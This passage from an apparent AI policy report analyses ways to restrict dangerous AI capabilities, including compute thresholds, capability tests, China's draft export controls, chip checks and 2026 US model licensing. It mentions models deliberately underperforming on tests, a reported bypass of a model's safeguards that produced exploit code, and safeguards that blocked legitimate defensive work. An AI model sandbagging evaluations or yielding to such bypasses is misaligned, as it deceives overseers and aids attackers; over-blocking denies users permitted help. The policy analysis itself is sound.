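| 10 (illustration) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^28 |

At the middle estimate of eight months, an ability that once needed 10^26 FLOP drops below even the EU's line after about 27 months.

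A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. GPT-4 was probably the only model above 10^25 FLOP when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A regulator who fears a particular ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, should lower the threshold by g each year, while one who only wants to watch the leading developers should raise it as their training runs grow. A regulator with both aims needs two thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department will send the legislature recommended updates every year from 2027.

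Training compute is little help in judging how dangerous a specialised model is. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower threshold was based on a guess about which models would be dangerous.

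### Tested capability

A capability test measures the danger more directly, so the line does not move when training costs fall. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice network, or compare how well beginners do a laboratory task with and without its help. The laboratory comparison is slower and more expensive but more informative, because a model can answer exam questions about viruses without helping someone who has never worked in a laboratory very much.

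Experts can still disagree about what the results mean. Özcan and colleagues compare reports from the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both found that a person still needed considerable expertise to make a biological weapon with AI. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and saw little immediate danger, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Regulators who read only one of the reports might draw very different lines depending on which one they read.

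Tests can also miss abilities. A model might deliberately do badly, or the testers might not find the instructions that bring out an ability. Someone may also improve the model later with better tools or more training. Because an open release is permanent, tests done before it have to leave a margin for such improvements over the following years, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

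Compute thresholds and testing work better together. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. Testing every model would catch nine dangerous ones and wrongly block about 25 safe ones. Now suppose regulators test only the 50 models above a compute threshold, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. They would catch about eight dangerous models and wrongly block about two safe ones. On average, about one more dangerous model would be released, but regulators would run far fewer tests and block far fewer safe models. That tradeoff is worthwhile for harms that society can repair, but probably not for a pandemic. Regulators could reduce the risk by also testing models below the threshold that are distilled from a restricted model or trained on data about pathogens.

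### Field of use and identity

Restricting AI by field works best when the danger comes from where the AI is used. An AI that sets the dose in a radiotherapy machine needs strict rules even if it's small and simple. The EU's rules for critical infrastructure follow this approach. But rules that cover a field too broadly would also restrict a spelling checker in a defence ministry, and rules based on a product's stated purpose would miss a general model that someone puts to a forbidden use. Chinese researchers adapted Llama for military intelligence even though its licence forbade this. Field of use is therefore a good basis for rules about deploying AI but a poor one for deciding who may have the weights.

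Drawing the line by identity has the opposite problem, because it limits who can possess or access AI but has little to do with what they do afterwards. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, reported that the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew the models, and by early July the bulletin was reporting that the department had revoked its order. A ban on all foreigners blocks allied governments and foreign cancer researchers as well as spies, and does nothing about a dangerous citizen.

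False identities are also common. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stout still thinks governments should regulate access services rather than model weights, because service providers can see payments, account creation and patterns of use, and can often prevent abuse more cheaply than anyone else.

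American law already tends to make AI services easier to restrict than downloadable models. Stout explains that putting a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, does not stop an American from downloading its public model. US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely, and a ban under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Restrictions on services will therefore probably survive in court more often than restrictions on files. But services may not pose the greatest danger, since no provider monitors private copies.

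### Rank relative to the frontier

Under a ranking rule, a government might restrict the world's ten best models, or any model less than a year behind the leader. The line moves as new models come out, so nobody has to update a threshold. If developers release 20 models a year that each beat all earlier ones, a model that starts at the top leaves the top ten after about six months.

Drawing the line by rank suits a country that wants to keep a commercial or military lead, but it makes less sense for safety. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because ten better models exist. The rule could only protect people if they used the delay to prepare, and how much time they would have depends on the capability lag. Ranking also needs an agreed scale. Leaderboards often rank the same models differently, a developer can withhold its scores, and a specialised biology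 model might come last in a general ranking while being the most dangerous model on the list.

### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed the most detailed official line so far. Their proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of controlled exports (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* describes the technical criteria (荣, 2026).

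| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services | Models trained on "important data", or that reach 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for key information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents that meet set performance levels |
| Cybersecurity | Generating and mutating malicious code | Finding software vulnerabilities |
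| Hardware | Nothing that 荣 mentions | Advanced chip design and technology for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and "important data" is the class below it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an industry researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, who sees the two tiers as a way to match the controls to how a model will be used. A data criterion makes sense if a model might reveal state secrets, but it is a poor guide to danger in general, because a developer could train an excellent cyberattack tool using only public data.

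A model's core technology is restricted if the model reaches any one of the compute, parameter or rank limits. This closes some gaps but also covers very different models. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It would cross the parameter limit with less than a tenth of the compute needed to reach the compute limit. 荣 reports that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its world ranking would make it restricted if its weights weren't already public.

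The limits for agents are even more specific. An agent can fall under the controls if it breaks a job into at least 20 steps, coordinates at least 60 agents at once or chooses among at least 200 outside tools, provided that it also meets targets for accuracy or success. Separate criteria cover fast decision-making systems that beat 90% of people at standard games. Companies can check their products against such exact limits, but they could also stay below the tool limit by supporting 199 tools. The limits also measure an agent's usefulness at least as much as its danger. Many ordinary office products may cross them within a year or two, although the ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced.

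金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation that the limits depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts as an export. Letting foreigners use it through an API (a connection through which other software can send it requests), a website or an app does not, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a device. A Chinese company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence.

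The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) adds that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would let exports go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. Baidu would therefore need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, at one bank in Singapore, but could apparently release it openly worldwide with an automatic one.

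This makes more sense as a way to protect ownership and know-how than as a way to stop misuse, because open release is the only one of these transfers that nobody can reverse. A company that publishes weights keeps its staff, its training methods and its next model in China, and gains users abroad. The case of Manus fits this reading. The start-up developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and 荣 regards the case as an important reason for the new rules. The ministry also gives safety reasons, and the ban on exporting malicious-code technology is consistent with them, since an attacker outside the government could use such technology against infrastructure.

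Stout would monitor access services and leave weights unrestricted. The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse, licensing private transfers of weights and leaving access services unrestricted. Both would leave most open releases alone. The Chinese approach keeps the model where its owner can monitor it and switch it off, but foreigners could still distil it through the API, as Chinese laboratories reportedly did with Claude.

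The draft is less strict than an idea officials had discussed with companies in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a report based on Reuters, says they considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the government later wanted to do that, an obvious first step would be to stop licensing open releases automatically.

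Public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the limits are still proposals. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that this includes exports that had begun but were not complete. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and the government will learn from the registrations which technologies companies want to export before it settles the limits.

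### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the think tank CFG propose several tiers of access, based on how much risk a model poses, rather than a single line between open and closed models. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could get structured access through a "sandbox", a controlled environment for experiments. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

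Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because developers currently make these judgements alone and reach different conclusions. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That month DeepSeek released an updated version of its open-weight model R1, which Özcan and colleagues say did better than Opus 4 on combined capability tests. The contrast is a good argument for a shared standard, but it is weaker evidence that R1 was equally dangerous, because a general score may not reflect knowledge of weapons.

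The tier for verified researchers is the hardest to maintain. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 63%, compared with 9.5% for 100 researchers. A model that would be disastrous if leaked should therefore stay in the sandbox, even though researchers would have less freedom to modify it and the host could watch their work. Downloads for verified researchers are better suited to models whose public release would be harmful but tolerable.

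Tiers also let a developer begin cautiously. A model can move from a sandbox to verified downloads and then to the public as defences improve, but it can't move back. A developer in doubt should start with the more restricted tier, as long as someone has to review the decision by a fixed date. Without a deadline, a company could cite safety indefinitely to avoid competition.

### One project for pretraining

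Drawing the line by stage of production would come closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Developers usually build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. One design would give a Western project the sole right to increase the scale of pretraining and have it test its models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

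The project could not sell services, so it could not charge monopoly prices to the public or use large profits for political lobbying. Western companies would compete on products without racing one another to train ever larger models. This resembles an electricity market where one company owns the transmission lines and many others sell power to homes.

The proposed design's central weakness is that post-training can add a lot of ability for little money. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised its base model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. The company said that making R1 from the base model cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost it gave for the base model. Under the proposed design, private companies would do this work after the central project had finished its safety tests. The companies could race at this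 later stage instead, and one of them might make a harmless base model dangerous after the project had approved it. Someone would also have to test the finished models.

The project would also have to do some post-training to find out what its models could do, and the design lets it build AI agents to help with its research. Those agents might be more capable than anything the companies could sell. A rule against selling products would limit the project's income, but not what its managers could secretly do with the agents. Outside monitors would need to see how the project used them, and some of the monitors should answer to someone other than the government that runs the project.

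Giving the companies the weights would create several more places where thieves could steal them. The project could instead keep the weights on its own machines and let companies adapt the models there, but it could then cut off a company that criticised it. One remedy would be to guarantee every qualified company access on the same published terms, with a court or independent regulator to settle disputes. Acheson's committee faced a similar problem with fuel for power stations, since a country that depended on the international authority for its electricity would have wanted the same guarantee.

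## How could the line be enforced?

A rule about who may hold an AI capability is useful only if someone can detect a violation and act on it. Opportunities to do so arise along the supply chain, from the sale of a chip to the use of a finished model.

| Instrument | What the enforcer can see | What it misses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The first buyer and the declared destination | Smuggling, resale and rented chips | In force since 2022 |
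| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips whose owners never connect them | Optional software |
| Cloud customer checks | Who pays, and for how many chips | What the chips compute | Ordinary business checks, few legal duties |
| Weight security | Unusual access and large transfers of data | Trusted insiders, skilled state attackers | In use, with no proof against states |
| Model licensing | Models that developers submit | Secret, foreign and already public models | Improvised in the United States |
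| Structured access | Users' identities and requests | Users' intentions | In commercial use |
| International inspection | Sites that states declare | Sites they hide | A proposal |

### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to China. The rules define these chips mainly by their performance, so a manufacturer can design one that falls just below the limit. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover them. A political decision can also loosen the limit. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

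Export officials know little about what happens to a chip after the first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

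A location check could reveal that a chip has left the country its buyer named. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 km. The chip is therefore within 1,500 km and cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 km away. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The check is too coarse to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on, and a smuggler who extracted the key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Beijing.

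Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks for exported chips. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but the missed checks would give investigators a lead if a register showed who had bought it. A chip that stops working without a renewed certificate, which no government requires yet, would be a stronger control because it would not depend on investigators finding anyone.

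### Data centres and cloud customers

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department has long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In June 2026 Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items.

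Cloud providers could narrow this gap by checking their customers as banks do. Providers know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. They often cannot see what the chips compute, but a very large training run is hard to disguise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. That is 30,000 chips running for a little over three months, at a cost of roughly $140 million if an hour on one chip is priced at $2. As with DNA orders, a customer could split the job among several providers, so someone would have to compare their records.

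Belfield, writing in 2024 when President Biden's order on AI was still in force, starts from the order's reporting requirements, which covered large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs. Belfield suggests that auditors could later send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation, which protects the customer's secrets.

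Random checks of this kind can require little testing. If a tenth of a data centre's chips are secretly busy, 44 random challenges have a 99% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one chip in a hundred is busy, the same chance requires 459 challenges. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the data centre, but the method works only for chips on the auditor's list.

### Model weights

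Someone who steals a model's weights avoids every control on chips and training. Belfield uses RAND's scale of five security levels. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fourth and fifth are meant for attacks by states. No company met the third level in 2024.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most capable model's weights. Such a limit works because weights take up far more space than the text a model sends to customers. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, so a thief limited to a megabyte per second would need almost 12 days to copy it. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens per second to customers. The limit gives monitors time to notice a theft, but it does not stop an insider who can switch it off or carry away a disk. Because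 theft leaves the original in place, a company may also not know it has lost control of a model.

### The American case of 2026

At the start of 2026 the United States had no licensing system for AI models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyberattack and defence abilities. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and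 officials would choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and some critics feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for selected defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either version, even a foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

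The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company tested other models and found that some weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the code. If so, the suspension kept nothing important from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

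On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

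OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview launched with about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding who gets early access, as the companies had previously done. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

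Officials completed the framework in early August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. This is a strange place to draw the line if the aim is to prevent misuse, because nobody can withdraw an open model, whereas Anthropic withdrew a closed one within hours. The exemption may do little harm while American open models trail the closed ones, but it would matter a great deal if one caught up.

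### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had argued this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard, decides who gets early access and influences when the public gets access. People elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary approval system.

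Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's path. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, less than the longest review under the framework, but the next suspension may be longer. In effect, the order's common standard became a form of permission because the government had already shown that it could stop a model.

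The legal basis for this is uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on its powers to control emerging technologies and to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, the department may have been treating a model itself, not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The department also treated remote use as an export, although three of its own published opinions suggested otherwise, and applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner in the world. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute.

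No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a First Amendment problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech but would give any licensing system the protections that speech requires. A secret letter with no deadline would not meet the standard the Supreme Court set in a 1965 film censorship case, which requires a censor to go to court promptly and prove that a film lacks constitutional protection.

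Secrecy was a problem from the beginning. Commerce regularly sends private "is-informed" letters, often in the chip trade, telling companies that they need a licence to deal with a particular customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented and criticizes it for leaving industry and the public uninformed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

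The August framework is secret too, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The government released 132 pages after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed very little of the framework. In November the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

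The test questions should stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn what the government fears, but this reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Conner's open questions include which models are covered and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so a ban on sharing would remove an independent check.

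Discretion is dangerous even if every decision so far was honest. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or that delays a company while approving a competitor that the president's family has invested in. The government was already in court with Anthropic over its military contract when it sent the June letter, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. More than 100 security researchers objected that the suspension hampered defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

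The government argues that officials had to act on a risk they had assessed themselves. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told the committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said another part of Commerce assesses frontier models, that no interagency review was required, and that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive abilities supported concern about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress concedes that the suspension may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

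Speed is the best argument for acting by letter, since writing a rule can take months and an attacker could use a dangerous model within days. But the need for speed justifies an emergency order much better than it justifies a permanent system of private requests. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

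### Structured access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a good example of structured access, because two groups use the same underlying model on different terms. Requests from Fable's users pass through classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything that looks like preparation for an attack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more false alarms in routine programming.

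False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare and defenders ask similar questions. Suppose one in 10,000 requests about software flaws comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Only about one in 500 blocked requests would then come from an attacker. A stricter classifier would block even more defenders, so the provider needs to know who is asking.

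Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak try to solve this by choosing who gets access first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the Mythos 5 group as a small number of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. These partners can look for flaws and repair them before attackers have a comparable model. There is some evidence that this works. Uren (2026) says in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the programmes have let leading security firms and researchers search major open-source projects. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July. AI tools probably found them, though nobody had confirmed this or traced the discoveries to either programme.

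Both programmes favour organisations that are already well connected. The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Small operators may benefit more from the repairs than from access to a model they lack the staff to use.

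The programmes failed to help one capable defender in July 2026. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, tried to use closed frontier models to analyse records of an intrusion into its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where such work usually takes days, and no sensitive data left the company.

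Providers could prevent some refusals by registering incident investigators in advance and giving them emergency access. That would not solve the privacy problem, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to evade its safeguards. A company whose records contain stolen passwords has good reason not to send them anywhere. The case therefore supports keeping a capable open model available for defence. It does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers, who can run GLM 5.2 just as easily.

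Some disputes over structured access are about how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that measures how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it needs and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would probably score low on the first of these. A shared scale would give governments a stated reason to act in one case and not in another, though it would be better if an independent body did the scoring.

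### What a ban on open weights would require

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), published by Lawfare, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether a government wants to stop new releases, stop businesses from using existing models or remove the copies people already have.

A government could feasibly stop new releases at home, because few companies can train a frontier model and it can fine those that publish one. Copies already released do not improve much without further training, so attackers who relied on them would fall behind over time. But a foreign developer could publish a model, and the government would then have to block downloads from ordinary websites and file-sharing networks or persuade the developer's country to impose the same ban.

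A ban on use would work mainly against organisations that obey the law or are easy to find. Regulators could inspect large companies and order cloud providers not to host certain models. This would stop most commercial use of the largest models, because they need expensive hardware. A ban would also have deprived Hugging Face of GLM 5.2. Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open models partly for this reason, and also because these models are cheaper and customers can run them privately.

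Once people have downloaded a model, removing every copy is close to impossible. A model with 2 trillion parameters stored at four bits each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in a little over two hours on a gigabit connection. Nobody has a complete list of who downloaded the model, and each holder can make more copies. Filters could look for the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. To be sure no copies were left, police would have to search private computers in every country.

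The United States has tried to contain software before. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, when American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996, when PGP could no longer be contained. AI weights are much larger files than PGP, but internet connections are also much faster now.

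### Belfield's four institutions

National controls do not bind foreign developers, so Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another. The first, domestic regulation, would require companies to notify the government of planned frontier training runs, and later to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. Companies would also have to meet security standards, accept audits of their data centres and pass independent tests before release. The other three institutions would make these rules international.

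| Institution | Main task | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Control large training runs within one country | Companies report every large run and data centre |
| International AI Agency, an "IAEA for AI" | Harmonise and monitor national rules, and share benefits | National regulators enforce the agreed safeguards |
| Secure Chips Agreement, an "NPT for AI" | Allow advanced chips only into countries with certified rules | Each chip is where the register places it |
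| Allied public-private partnership | Carry out frontier training jointly at secure sites | Members run no secret rival project, and the joint project keeps its own limits |

The model for the agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, start by jointly testing models and later try inspecting data centres. The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows why access to declared sites is not enough. Iraq accepted inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

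The largest AI projects would be difficult to hide. Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. But the 30,000 chips in the earlier example would need only about 40 megawatts, which is within the range of an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors could not tell from satellite images whether such a building was used to train AI or store files, so they would need chip registers, purchase records and access to the site.

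The chip agreement would offer a bargain like that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear energy, but the reward would be advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity and a documented chain of owners. Random audits would check the records, and features built into the chips could later do some of this checking. The bargain is attractive only while the members control the supply. China makes its own AI chips, so the threat of exclusion will weaken as those chips improve. The NPT also did not bind every country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

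The allied partnership would need less inspection of private companies, because frontier training would happen at a few shared sites, but more inspection of governments. Members would have to trust that no partner was copying the weights for its own project, and excluded countries would want proof that the alliance was not preparing to use its models against them. Belfield's last phase is therefore an agreement with adversaries. Any country that offered such proof would risk revealing how its models work.

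All four institutions assume that frontier AI will continue to need enormous concentrations of computing power. Belfield says the case for them would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could train models well across scattered computers. Even if the assumption holds, inspectors would have no established way to find out what a chip is computing without exposing its owner's secrets.

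## Would restricted capabilities spread anyway?

A government can stop a company from selling a model, but other developers can still learn to build one like it. Researchers estimate the capability lag between closed and open-weight models by finding the first closed model that did as well as a new open-weight model on the same tests, then counting the time between the two releases.

### Measurements of the lag

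For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours and 32 steps to take over. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

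CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, assessed the same model on both general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of cyber tests, while its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

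| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | The leading ones since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, whole network | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
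| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

Open models have since repeated the big jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's July results had not shown whether open models would do so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

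### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days between. If every new open model arrived 64 days behind and developers released one every 90 days, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109.

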